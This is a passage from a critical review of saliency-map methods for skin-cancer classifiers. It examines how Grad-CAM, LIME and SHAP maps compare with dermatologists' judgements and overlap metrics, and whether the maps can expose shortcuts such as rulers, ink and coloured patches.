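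Sun and colleagues also compared maps for two different diagnoses of the same photograph. In one case, the network gave a vascular lesion a 75% probability of being a naevus and a 24% probability of being a vascular lesion, and all three methods produced different maps for the two diagnoses. In another, it classified a naevus as a dermatofibroma, a harmless fibrous lump, with 95% confidence. Grad-CAM's two maps were almost identical, even though the network gave the correct diagnosis a probability of only 0.2%, while kernel SHAP's values for the correct diagnosis were all close to zero. Sun and colleagues count this against both methods. Their criticism of kernel SHAP is somewhat harsh, because values close to zero are reasonable for a diagnosis that the network had almost ruled out, a fact that Grad-CAM's rescaling hides.

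The methods conflicted most on melanomas that the network had misclassified as naevi with more than 90% confidence. In one case, LIME's map showed most of the lesion as evidence for melanoma, while kernel SHAP's marked a region as evidence against it. When Sun and colleagues gave the network only that region, it classified it as not melanoma, as kernel SHAP's map would suggest. They still preferred LIME's explanation, concluding that the network had learned what melanoma looks like but had based this decision on part of the lesion. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the original photograph showed the whole lesion and the network still classified it as a naevus. LIME's map supported the correct diagnosis, so it didn't explain why the network had given the wrong one.

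On clinical relevance, Sun and colleagues found Grad-CAM's maps from the last layers too coarse, and they warn that using earlier layers would reduce the method to "a glorified edge detector". They judged the superpixel methods more favourably because their patches mark out a lesion's border and colours, which makes the maps easier to compare with the ABCD rule. But the segmentation algorithm draws those borders beforehand, without using the network.

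In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila (2024) made a similar comparison with a newer network, an Inception-v4. It separated melanomas from benign lesions with an average AUC of about 90% over six runs. They applied Grad-CAM, Score-CAM (which weights the channels without using gradients), LIME and SHAP to photographs that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. The maps differed from method to method. The methods measure different things, so this doesn't prove that any of the maps is wrong, but a clinician with four different heatmaps of one lesion would still have no way to choose among them.

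In Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues' example photographs, most of the methods highlighted artefacts such as gel bubbles and ruler marks. The researchers found the maps insufficient even when they highlighted the lesion, because such maps amount to "the classifier predicts the melanoma class because there is a skin lesion". Young and colleagues had made much the same complaint five years earlier.

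Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues reviewed 42 studies from 2020 to 2023 that explained networks for dermoscopic images. Eighteen used the maps only to show that the classifier focused on the lesion or parts of it. Only nine measured the quality of the explanations with numbers, most often by comparing the map with the lesion's outline. *Robustness, Stability, and Fidelity of Explanations* (Saarela and Geogieva, 2022) went further, but it tested integrated gradients and LIME rather than Grad-CAM or kernel SHAP. Integrated gradients was more stable and robust, while LIME's maps seemed more intuitive. Draelos and Carin likewise found HiResCAM more reliable and Grad-CAM more plausible.

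### Newer architectures

Recent studies have applied saliency maps to vision transformers more readily than they have checked those maps. *SkinGenBench* (2025) compares Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 and a transformer trained to detect melanoma. The ResNet-50's maps were compact and followed the edge of the lesion, while the transformer's spread beyond it, which the paper attributes to transformers' lower spatial precision. *Enhancing Skin Disease Classification Leveraging Transformer-based Deep Learning Architectures and Explainable AI* (2024) shows both Grad-CAM and SHAP maps for three kinds of transformer and treats highlights outside the skin as a sign of a weaker model. *Explainable depth-wise and channel-wise fusion models for multi-class skin lesion classification* interprets scattered SHAP values in four models as evidence that they rely on noise or clinically meaningless features.

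All three papers assess the maps mainly by eye and attribute differences between them to differences between models, but the saliency method could be responsible instead. In a transformer, each patch can take in information from every other patch, so a bright patch outside the lesion may hold information from inside it. Scattered SHAP values could result from too few samples or from superpixels that are too small, as Sun and colleagues' reruns suggest. Rerunning the maps, retraining the same architecture and comparing maps of unrelated lesions would distinguish some of these explanations, and none of these checks requires a new method.

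## Do the highlighted areas match what dermatologists look for?

A saliency map can be stable and pass a sanity check but still highlight nothing a dermatologist would use. Two studies compared Grad-CAM maps directly with medical judgement, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (2023), Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues had two dermatologists grade heatmaps of 100 melanomas against the ABC criteria of asymmetry, border and colour. Grad-CAM's maps agreed fully or partly with the lesions in 93.6% of the gradings. Nunnari and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with experts' outlines of five dermoscopic structures in 1,963 photographs. The maps and outlines had a mean Jaccard index (shared area divided by total area covered) of at most about 0.14, while networks trained to find the structures reached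 about 0.31.

Both results can be true of the same maps, because the two studies scored very different things.

### How the dermatologists graded the maps

Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues used a classifier with an AUC of 0.94. Another network first outlined the lesion in each photograph and removed most of the surrounding skin, so the maps had little else to highlight. All 100 lesions were melanomas that the classifier had recognised. The study included no naevi, missed melanomas or untrained network for comparison, so it can't show whether a bad classifier's maps would have scored worse.

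The two dermatologists, who also co-wrote the paper, graded each lesion from 0 to 2 for asymmetry and for border irregularity. They then graded the map on similar scales while viewing the photograph, but did not know which method had produced the map. Equal grades counted as total agreement, and grades one point apart as partial agreement. For Grad-CAM, 40.0% of the gradings across all three criteria showed total agreement and 53.6% showed partial agreement, so partial agreement makes up more than half of the headline figure.

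Partial agreement, meaning grades at most one point apart, is easy to get on a three-point scale. Two independent random grades, with 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, are that close 78% of the time. A map that always got a 1 would be within one point of the grade for every lesion.

The grades for asymmetry and border also ignore position. If a lesion is misshapen at the upper left and its map is bright only at the lower right, both are asymmetrical, so their asymmetry grades can match completely. The lesion's border grade depends on how much of its edge is irregular, and the map's border grade depends on how much of that edge is highlighted. If the left side is irregular and the map highlights the right side, both can get a 1.

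Only the colour grade compared where the heatmap and the abnormalities were. The dermatologists imagined a heatmap of the most important colour abnormalities and judged how well the real one matched it. Even for this grade, a map that was blue or purple over more than 75% of the abnormal area was rated as partial agreement, although those colours mark the areas that contributed least to the output.

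Eigen-CAM, one of the other methods, serves as an unintended control. It extracts the main pattern from the last layer's feature maps and never uses the score for a diagnosis, so its map of an image would be the same whether the diagnosis being explained was melanoma or naevus. One dermatologist wrote that it creates a rectangle over the central area, and the other that "it only points to the lesion". It still reached 86.4% total or partial agreement. On colour it did slightly better than Grad-CAM, with total agreement in 37.5% of gradings against 34.5%. A map that contains nothing specific to melanoma can therefore achieve most of Grad-CAM's 93.6% agreement.

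Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues recognise much of this. They call Eigen-CAM's colour match indiscriminate, and they suspect that LIME scored well on asymmetry because melanomas are usually asymmetrical and LIME's maps almost always are too. They also concede that their experiment can't show whether the methods pick out the same features as the experts, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that there is significant agreement between the maps and the clinical features.

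Both dermatologists ranked Grad-CAM first or second, and one explained that it points correctly to the whole lesion, which is praise for localisation. LIME came second in the agreement scores, but both put it in one of the last two places, so the scores didn't capture what they valued in a map.

### How the structure masks scored them

Nunnari and colleagues used photographs of melanomas and naevi from the 2018 ISIC challenge. For each photograph, experts had outlined any pigment network, negative network (a mesh of pale lines), globules, streaks and milia-like cysts (small pale round bodies). To compare a heatmap with the outlined areas, the researchers kept only the parts brighter than a threshold. They tried 11 thresholds and, for each structure, reported the one with the highest mean overlap, so the reported overlaps are best cases.

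| Structure | Photographs | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 1,502 | 0.141 | 0.133 |
| Globules | 601 | 0.067 | 0.079 |
| Milia-like cysts | 574 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| Negative network | 188 | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| Streaks | 98 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| All five combined | 1,963 | 0.132 | 0.136 |

Nunnari and colleagues point out that 0.136 is almost half the score of the challenge's best entry (0.307), and suggest that heatmaps could stand in for a trained structure detector where no outlines exist. This interpretation is generous, since they don't report what a map with no information about the structures would score.

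The low figures don't prove that the networks didn't use dermoscopic structures either. Many structures are smaller than a cell of the Grad-CAM grid, and even the specialised networks matched the experts' outlines poorly. The masks also leave out the blue-whitish veil, irregular blotches, atypical vessels and regression structures, which are all on the seven-point checklist. If a network correctly relied on a blue-whitish veil, a saliency map that accurately showed this would score lower.

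Nunnari and colleagues then asked whether overlap could reveal mistakes. For the VGG16, the mean overlap was 0.135 for melanomas it recognised and 0.086 for those it missed. They suggest that a doctor might rightly doubt a melanoma diagnosis if the map lies away from the structures. But the low overlap was for melanomas the network had missed, not for lesions it had wrongly diagnosed as melanoma. Misclassified naevi, including all those mistaken for melanoma, had a slightly higher mean overlap than correctly classified ones (0.143 against 0.134).

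The difference for melanomas would also help little with a single patient. By the paper's rank test, a recognised melanoma had a larger overlap than a missed one in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With the ResNet-50, the missed melanomas had the larger mean overlap, though that difference was not statistically significant.

### Why the marked area decides the score

Suppose a lesion fills 30% of a photograph, and a pigment network entirely inside it fills 10% of the photograph. A saliency map that covers the lesion exactly has a Jaccard index of 30/30 = 1.0 against the lesion and 10/30 = 0.33 against the pigment network. These scores depend only on the areas, so the map would get the same scores whether the classifier had used the pigment network, the colour of the lesion or a tint from the camera.

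The same map scores lower against smaller structures. If the lesion's streaks filled 1% of the photograph, the map would score 0.03 against them. The table's mean scores of 0.04 to 0.06 for streaks are therefore about what one might expect from maps that simply cover a good part of the lesion.

In the melanoma that Nunnari and colleagues use as an example, the structures fill 6.4% of the photograph, so a map that highlighted everything would score 0.064. At their best thresholds, the VGG16's map scored 0.243 and the ResNet-50's 0.174, both well above 0.064. But a plain outline of the lesion would equal the VGG16's score if the lesion filled 26% of the photograph, and would beat the ResNet-50's if it filled less than 37%. The researchers had an outline of this lesion and could have computed the outline's score.

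This largely explains the gap between the two studies. A broad bright patch on the lesion touches the border, covers the unusual colours and is probably somewhat lopsided, so a dermatologist finds at least partial agreement. But it covers far more skin than the structures do, so its Jaccard index against them is low.

### A 70% rule that would reject the best map

In *EnsembleSkinNet*, Cherukuri and Vara Prasad (2025) combine four networks and report 98.3% accuracy on HAM10000. They conclude from an "explainability accuracy" of 93.6% that the model's visual reasoning matches what an expert would expect. This figure is the share of photographs in which the Grad-CAM map overlaps a dermatologist's outline of the lesion by at least 70%, regardless of which features inside the outline the map highlights.

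In the example above, the map that covers the lesion exactly would pass. A map that marked only the pigment network would fail, because its Jaccard index against the lesion would be 0.33, but it would be much better evidence that the classifier uses what dermatologists look for.

The definition is also ambiguous, because Cherukuri and Vara Prasad describe it both as 70% overlap with the lesion and as a Jaccard index of at least 0.7. A map that highlighted the whole photograph would cover 100% of the lesion but have a Jaccard index of only 0.30. The definition doesn't specify the brightness at which a pixel counts as highlighted, and that choice could change the result a good deal. The paper gives the result as 93.6% in the abstract and discussion but 96.5% in the table of results.

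If the rule is a Jaccard index of 0.7, the figure is surprisingly high. In *PEFT-MedSAM*, Channa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a U-Net, a standard network for outlining objects, to outline skin lesions. Its mean Jaccard index was 0.795 on 519 photographs. The comparison is rough because the photographs are different, but one wouldn't expect blurred heatmaps from networks trained only on diagnoses to exceed 0.7 more than nine times out of ten.

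### Comparing maps with regions that doctors marked

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, compared Grad-CAM maps from two ResNet-50 classifiers with the regions of dermoscopic images that clinicians had marked to explain their diagnoses. These regions are a more relevant reference than the lesion's outline. One classifier had learned from the annotations of 14 dermatologists to detect specific criteria, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and it diagnosed melanoma when it found at least two. The other had learned without the annotations.

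The comparison used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Over 1,120 images, the mean was 0.48 for the classifier trained on annotations and 0.39 for the other, which correspond to Jaccard indices of roughly 0.32 and 0.24. So training on annotations brought the maps closer to the clinicians' regions. But highlighting the whole lesion would also score about 0.48 if the clinicians' regions filled about a third of it, and more if they filled a larger share.

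Chanda and colleagues also divided each map's mean brightness inside the lesion by its mean brightness outside. The ratio was 35.9 for the classifier trained on annotations and 4.1 for the other, but their accuracies, averaged over melanomas and naevi, were nearly the same, at 81% and 80%. Readers should therefore be wary of treating a heatmap concentrated on the lesion as a sign of a better classifier.

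There is also no single set of features that all dermatologists look for. When two clinicians chose criteria from a list to explain the same lesion, their choices overlapped with a mean Dice coefficient of 0.28. The classifier's criteria overlapped with a clinician's about as much, at 0.27. These figures measure overlap between the names of the criteria, so they don't set an upper limit on the overlap between regions.

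Such a limit requires several people to mark the same images. *Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova, 2023) used ordinary clinical photographs of conditions such as acne and psoriasis, on which eight dermatologists had marked the visible signs. It compared each dermatologist's markings with the combined markings of the other seven, and Grad-CAM maps from 11 kinds of network with the markings of all eight. The networks scored between 0.35 and 0.46 on a version of the Dice coefficient that uses the map's brightness directly, without a threshold.

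For individual signs, Jalaboi and colleagues report only sensitivity, the share of the marked area that the map covers. They reason that a map shouldn't be penalized for extending beyond one sign, because a good map may have to cover several at once. But a map that is bright everywhere has perfect sensitivity. NASNetMobile, which was mediocre at diagnosis, had the highest sensitivity of the networks, possibly because its maps were broader than the others.

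*MultiTask Learning AI system to assist BCC diagnosis with dual explanation* (2024) compares its Grad-CAM maps with experts' outlines of the dermoscopic patterns of basal cell carcinoma and finds that the maps consistently highlight clinically relevant regions. It concludes that this makes Grad-CAM a "clinically validated explanation mechanism". Outlines of individual patterns are the right reference for claims about which features a map highlights, but matching them makes a map plausible without showing that it is faithful to how the classifier made its prediction.

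Researchers can also train a network to produce maps that match what dermatologists look for. In *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback*, Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag (2023) added the overlap between the Grad-CAM map and the 2018 structure masks to the training objective. Training on diagnoses alone gave a mean Jaccard index of 0.10. Training on both diagnoses and maps raised it to 0.127 and left the average sensitivity, the share of each diagnosis that the network recognised, at 0.70. Training on the maps alone raised the index to 0.18, but sensitivity fell to 0.66.

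Kadir and colleagues interpret the middle result as a better explanation with no loss in classification performance. It might be, but the network could also have learned to change its map while diagnosing lesions much as before. Even training on only the maps left the overlap far below the specialised networks' 0.31, so Grad-CAM's coarse grid may limit this score to low values.

### What a map has to beat

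For the claim that a classifier responds to the lesion, the simplest baseline is a disc in the middle of every photograph. Suppose all lesions were circles filling 30% of a square photograph. A centred disc of the same size would have a Jaccard index above 0.7 for any lesion whose centre was within 8% of the photograph's width from the middle. The disc would do worse on real lesions, which vary in size and shape, and we need to know how much worse to judge a figure like 93.6%.

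Channa and colleagues' result should also be compared with this baseline. They recorded whether the brightest point of each Grad-CAM map fell inside the lesion, and it did in 510 of 519 photographs (98.3%). They take this as objective evidence that the network concentrates on clinically relevant tissue, but a dot in the middle of each photograph would also hit every lesion that covers the centre. The maps also came from the U-Net, whose only task was to outline lesions, so they don't show how a classifier reaches a diagnosis. The transformer that the paper proposes scored much lower in early trials, and the researchers left it out of this analysis.

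A network with random weights is a stricter baseline than the disc because its maps have the same coarse grid and smooth enlargement as the trained classifier's.

To support the claim that a classifier uses dermoscopic structures, a saliency map has to match those structures better than the outline of the lesion does. In the example, the outline's Jaccard index against the pigment network is 0.33. Suppose a map marks half of the lesion, or 15% of the photograph. If it covers half of the pigment network, as a patch placed at random within the lesion would on average, its index is 5/(10 + 15 − 5) = 0.25. If it covers four-fifths of the network, its index is 8/(10 + 15 − 8) = 0.47, which is higher than the outline's and would be evidence that the map favours that part of the lesion.

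The random network is still necessary here because untrained filters may respond more to the fine lines of a pigment network than to plain skin. Researchers should also tune each baseline as much as they tune the heatmap. If they choose the best of 11 thresholds for the heatmap, they should choose the best of 11 sizes for the disc.

A classifier that responded only to the brown colour of the pigment network could still produce a map that beat all of these baselines.

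## What does the position of a map reveal about shortcuts?

A saliency map too coarse to distinguish a pigment network from brown colour might still show that a classifier responded to a ruler at the edge of the photograph. This suggests a more modest use for the maps in detecting shortcuts. If a map highlighted the lesion, it would rule out the classifier's reliance on rulers and ink, while highlighting elsewhere would be a warning.

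### The known shortcuts

Doctors often draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole, so ink in a photograph is a sign that somebody was worried. In a 2019 paper in *JAMA Dermatology*, Winkler and colleagues tested how ink affected a commercial classifier certified as a medical device. They used two photographs of each of 130 lesions (107 benign and 23 melanomas), one with ink and one without. The ink cut the classifier's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%, which raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58.

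Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, could not study that network because it is proprietary, so they trained others to have a similar fault. For one network, they removed ink-marked benign lesions from the training images and duplicated ink-marked melanomas. On Winkler and colleagues' photographs, the network's AUC fell from 0.990 without ink to 0.902 with it. They trained another network on images skewed in the same way towards rulers, and its AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.831 when they pasted rulers into the photographs. Because the skew was deliberate, these figures show how much an artefact can lower AUC, rather than how much it does in an ordinary classifier.

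Ordinary collections are skewed too, though less severely. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) used 21,654 images from the ISIC archive, of which 2,282 showed cancer. By their very rough count, rulers appear in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. At those rates, about 23% of the images with a ruler would show cancer, compared with 10% of those without. A network can lower its training error by treating a ruler as evidence of cancer, and both networks that Rieger and colleagues examined had learned to do so.

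Coloured patches are a much stronger cue, but they indicate that a lesion is benign rather than malignant. Rieger and colleagues found these patches, which they also call band-aids, in about half of the benign images in this collection and none of the cancerous ones.

Dark corners appear because the dermatoscope's lens and contact plate block light from the edges of the camera's sensor. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) note in *CAMEO* that the shape of the dark ring differs between devices, so it can unintentionally identify the clinic. If one clinic contributes more melanomas than another, the ring helps predict the diagnosis. Saliency maps for one of Young and colleagues' networks highlighted dark corners.

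In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) covered the lesions in two dermoscopic collections and trained networks on what was left. In the most extreme version, they used a box large enough to hide the lesion's outline and size. The networks still beat a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance, though the comparison is loose because the dermatologists had not trained on the quirks of these collections. The surroundings clearly contain information about the label, and nothing in ordinary training discourages a network from using it, but the experiment doesn't show that a network would do so when the lesion is visible.

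### A missing artefact leaves nothing to highlight

Rieger and colleagues trained two versions of a VGG16 to separate cancerous from benign lesions. They trained one normally and penalised the other whenever a patch contributed to its output, as measured by contextual decomposition. In photographs with a patch, the ordinary network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted the patch much more than the penalised network's maps did. Grad-CAM can therefore expose a shortcut that is visible in the photograph.

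In photographs without a patch, the two networks' maps were very similar. Someone who saw only those maps could not have told which network relied on patches.

Some of this similarity came from the design of the experiment. Rieger and colleagues froze the earlier layers and trained only the dense layers at the end, so both networks produced identical feature maps for each photograph. The two networks' Grad-CAM maps could therefore differ only in the weights given to those feature maps.

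Another, more general reason is that the lack of a patch is itself evidence of cancer when patches appear only in benign images. Cancers make up 10.5% of all the images in this collection but about 19% of those without a patch. A network can learn this as a higher starting score for cancer, which a patch then lowers. Suppose the starting score is 2, dark pigment in the lesion adds 1, and a patch subtracts 5. A dark naevus without a patch scores 3, and two-thirds of that score reflects the absence of a patch. Grad-CAM would highlight only the dark pigment, because it shows what the feature maps contribute and the starting score is a constant.

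Kernel SHAP would probably miss the shortcut as well, because hiding ordinary skin doesn't show how a patch would have changed the classifier's output, unless the fill happened to look like a patch.

This matters most when the classifier moves to a clinic that doesn't use patches. Every photograph there would get the higher starting score, so the network would raise too many false alarms while its maps stayed on the lesions. AUC might not reveal the problem, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking of the lesions. Rieger and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for the ordinary network, 0.88 for a network trained without any patched images, and 0.89 for the penalised network.

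In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square, so it often mistook sheep for cows in test photographs, which had no square. The Grad-CAM map that Bacha and George show for one of these mistakes mainly highlights the sheep. A more faithful variant such as HiResCAM would give the same map, because Grad-CAM's averaging fault doesn't affect a standard ResNet-18.

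To find the cause, Bacha and George had to search the training data for the images that had most influenced the mistaken prediction. They found sheep with red squares. One example can't show how often Grad-CAM fails in this way, but the failure is hard to avoid with any method that only divides credit among the parts of the photograph being classified.

### A cue spread over the whole photograph

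Some cues in a photograph have no particular position. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found one in a classifier based on CLIP, a kind of network that learns to match images with text. To separate melanomas from other lesions, they trained a linear classifier on the output of a version of CLIP for skin lesions. They then broke the network's internal representation of each image into components and calculated how much each contributed to the classifier's output. One of the most influential components for "non-melanoma" responded to a red hue.

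To check that the classifier relied on this hue, Dreyer and colleagues doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum. The classifier then recognised 59.9% of melanomas, down from 80.5%, while its accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Anyone who looked only at the average of the two accuracies would see a small drop, from 74% to 71%.

This effect may not come entirely from a shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues describe the red hue as a background artefact, but they recoloured the whole photograph, including the lesion, where redness can be clinically meaningful. Doubling the red value is also a drastic change. Still, they made a classifier much less sensitive to it by randomly varying the red component during training. That classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell by about 5 percentage points when they reddened the images, compared with about 21 for the original classifier.

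Dreyer and colleagues found the cue by studying components rather than heatmaps, so we can only infer what a heatmap would have shown. A simplified example suggests how Grad-CAM could miss a tint in a convolutional network. Suppose that in a map of 49 cells, the tint adds 2 to the score in every cell and the lesion adds 1 more in each of ten cells. The tint then contributes 98 of the 108 points, or 91%. The lesion cells have a value of 3 and the others a value of 2. When the software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, the lesion cells become 1 and the others become 0, just as they would if the tint had contributed nothing.

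Some software only divides the map by its highest value, which would leave the surrounding skin at two-thirds of full brightness. But if the tint lowers the melanoma score, as red did in Dreyer and colleagues' classifier, the cells on plain skin would be negative and the ReLU would set them to zero. Only lesion cells that remained positive would then be bright in the melanoma map.

Kernel SHAP would divide the tint's effect among the superpixels, so no single region would stand out because of it. If the method filled each hidden superpixel with its own average colour, the tint would remain in the image, and the method might attribute almost none of the prediction to it.

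Cameras are a likely source of such diffuse cues. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used each image's dimensions as a rough indicator of the camera that took it, and trained networks to discard information about the camera. With one network design, this training raised the AUC from 0.853 to 0.908 on a benchmark of 100 dermoscopic images, and from 0.768 to 0.857 on ordinary photographs from a different collection. It made almost no difference on a third set (0.819 and 0.817), and it lowered the AUC with some other designs. The gains suggest that some of the original networks had learned features of the cameras that did not carry over to new images.

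Shortcuts can also lie on the lesion itself. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei point out that cutting the lesion out of its surroundings doesn't remove artefacts on top of it. Hair or a gel bubble over the pigment would remain, and if a network used either one, a faithful map would highlight an area within the lesion.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Rieger and colleagues knew about the patches before they drew their maps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder case, in which someone doesn't know which artefact to expect. They planted artefacts in training images, confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them, and then asked whether explanations, including saliency maps, would reveal this reliance to such a person.

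The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know what to expect, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The saliency methods also sometimes indicated that a network depended on an artefact when it did not. The experiments did not use skin lesions, and a ruler is easier to notice than a blur. But a dermatologist looking at one heatmap usually doesn't know what to expect either, and the false alarms make a map that highlights areas off the lesion less reliable as a warning.

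### Does a map off the lesion mean the prediction is wrong?

Young and colleagues suggested that a clinician could ignore a prediction if its map highlighted areas far from the lesion. There is a good case for this, because the map only has to separate the lesion from a ruler several cells away, not identify a dermoscopic structure. The patches show that Grad-CAM can sometimes do this. The clinician can then crop out the ruler and run the classifier again. If the melanoma probability falls sharply, that is much stronger evidence than the map that the classifier relied on the ruler.

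A map that falls outside the lesion is more useful as a warning of a shortcut if sound predictions rarely produce such maps. Suppose 100 of 1,000 predictions rely on shortcuts, and the map falls outside the lesion in 60 of those and in 90 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 150 flagged predictions, 40% would rely on shortcuts, compared with 10% of all predictions. That would justify a second look at a flagged prediction but not discarding it, because 60% of flagged predictions are sound. The warning would also miss the other 40 predictions that rely on shortcuts, because their maps fall on the lesion. These rates are invented, and any proposal to use maps as warnings needs real ones.

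Results from Attia and Mukherjee suggest that the warning could appear very often. They combined the maps from two saliency methods, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) and integrated gradients, for 3,000 training images from HAM10000. In 52% of the combined maps, more than 40% of the total brightness lay in the border of the photograph. The same classifier classified 84.8% of the images correctly in a test set with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. If it was about as accurate on the 3,000 images, at least 70% of its flagged predictions would be correct, even if every mistake was flagged.

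Correct predictions can rest on shortcuts too, so this doesn't prove that the warnings were false. The threshold may also be too easy to exceed. If the border is a strip one-fifth of the image's width on each side, it covers 64% of the image, and a uniformly bright map would count as biased towards the background. Either way, a clinician who ignored every flagged prediction would lose half of the classifier's output.

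The skin around a lesion can also be medically informative. Actinic keratoses are rough patches caused by years of sun exposure, and they can develop into cancer. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues found that a network gave more weight to the surrounding skin when it predicted actinic keratosis than when it predicted other diagnoses. This makes medical sense because the surrounding skin is usually sun-damaged too. When the researchers taught medical students to look for this damage, the students became better at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses. A rule to ignore maps that highlight skin outside the lesion would have discarded predictions that people could learn from.

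A map can't show whether the network used the sun damage around a lesion as a dermatologist would or as a sign of which clinic took the photograph. If the Queensland practice that contributed to HAM10000 supplied most of the keratoses, damaged skin would also identify that clinic, as would anything else its photographs had in common. A bright area around the lesion would look the same in either case.

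The finding is also relevant to Attia and Mukherjee's claim that the healthy skin around the lesion carries no diagnostic information. Their classifier separates melanoma from all other lesions in HAM10000, including actinic keratoses, so nearby sun damage could be valid evidence against melanoma.

*Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification* compares DenseNet201 classifiers trained with and without the lesion's surroundings. On HAM10000, accuracy was 88.9% with complete photographs and 84.7% with lesions cut out of their background. On the larger ISIC 2019 collection, the figures were 84.2% and 79.2%. The surroundings therefore added four or five percentage points, although errors in cutting out the lesions may account for part of the gap. Some of the gain could come from sun damage and some from rulers or dark corners.

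The case for the warning is somewhat stronger for melanoma, because the surrounding skin has no equally well-known sign. A clinician can safely disregard a "benign" or "melanoma" output if they examine the lesion afresh. Without that examination, disregarding a "melanoma" output is unsafe, because a network can respond to a ruler beside a real melanoma. A bright Grad-CAM cell just outside the border may also reflect the lesion itself, since each cell draws on a wide area of the photograph.

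### Maps kept on the lesion by design

If a map off the lesion looks bad, researchers have a reason to build classifiers whose maps stay on it. This can improve the classifier, but it also makes a map on the lesion weaker evidence that the network uses clinical features. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often such a map appears when the network uses clinical features than when it uses a shortcut. Suppose the rates for an ordinary network are 90% and 40%. A map on the lesion then multiplies the odds that the network uses clinical features by 2.25. If a new design raises the rates to 99% and 95%, the map multiplies those odds by only 1.04.

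The main network in *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification*, for example, receives the cut-out lesion as a second input. In the paper's few examples, the network's Grad-CAM maps are tightly concentrated on the lesion, which the paper calls "a direct result of our architecture". Yet the paper also concludes from these maps that the network's accuracy comes from learning the correct pathological features.

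The design doesn't exclude the background. One DenseNet201 processes the complete photograph and another processes the cut-out lesion. The network combines their features through cross-attention, which uses the lesion's features to help set the weight of each part of the photograph. The weighted features come from the complete photograph, so a ruler near the lesion could still affect them. The network also uses the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location on the body, which raised its accuracy on HAM10000 from 91.2% to 93.5%. A heatmap of the photograph can't show when one of these facts decided the diagnosis.

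Kadir and colleagues trained a network on its own maps, which raises a similar difficulty, because the maps may improve while the network diagnoses much as before. Rieger and colleagues partly avoided this circularity by penalising one kind of explanation and inspecting another, Grad-CAM. They also measured performance on images without patches, which doesn't depend on any map. Correcting a network's explanations can evidently make its diagnoses worse, since an older technique that penalises gradients reduced the AUC on those images from 0.87 to 0.75, although limited computer memory forced Rieger and colleagues to train it with different settings.

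Attia and Mukherjee's framework, CAMEO, uses maps to alter the training images. It turns each map into an outline of the lesion, keeps the pixels inside and repaints the surroundings with textured synthetic skin in one of six tones. A network trained on lesions with varied backgrounds should learn to rely less on the background. A bad map would produce a bad outline, so CAMEO first screens the maps for stability.

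To screen the images, Attia and Mukherjee add noise too faint for a person to notice, recompute the Grad-CAM map, and measure its SSIM with the original map. They do this three times for each image and take the average. They count an image as unstable if its average is below 0.7, which was true of 744 of the 3,000 images (24.8%). The average over all images was 0.758. CAMEO keeps the unstable images but repaints each of them twice instead of once, choosing from the full range of skin tones, so that the network gets more variation where the map is least trustworthy.

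A stable map can still be wrong, though screening for stability is a sensible precaution. Attia and Mukherjee interpret a high SSIM as a sign that the map is tied to a real property of the image. But a ruler is also a real property, and a network that always relied on rulers could produce very stable maps of them. Attia and Mukherjee acknowledge that a network can point to the background with high confidence. They deal with rulers by erasing the upper right part of every map, where rulers often appear in HAM10000. They also exclude the outer margin and keep only the largest remaining area.

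These rules push every outline towards the middle of the photograph, where most of the lesions are. The finished outlines had a mean Jaccard index of 0.422 with dermatologists' outlines of 2,332 lesions. Attia and Mukherjee present the method as a way to find lesions while staying faithful to the network. Like other overlap scores, this index should be compared with the score for an untrained network or a centred disc.

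The more informative tests of CAMEO change the background and check whether the diagnosis changes. Attia and Mukherjee report that training on repainted images reduced errors caused by the background nearly fourfold. The test images had synthetic backgrounds much like those in training, which favours CAMEO. On 100 real photographs of darker skin, half of them showing melanomas, the CAMEO network classified 66 correctly and the ordinary network 64.

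## Do heatmaps help dermatologists judge a prediction?

Rejecting predictions by a fixed rule about where the saliency map may fall would discard many sound ones. Dermatologists can instead weigh the map against the lesion, and might make good use of it even though it is unreliable on its own. To test this, researchers show them predictions with and without explanations and record their decisions.

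Such experiments can measure what share of lesions readers diagnose correctly (accuracy), how sure they are of their own diagnoses (confidence), how far they believe the system (trust), and whether they can tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. Only the last bears directly on clinical justification, because an explanation that makes readers equally ready to accept right and wrong predictions gives them no reason to rely on either.

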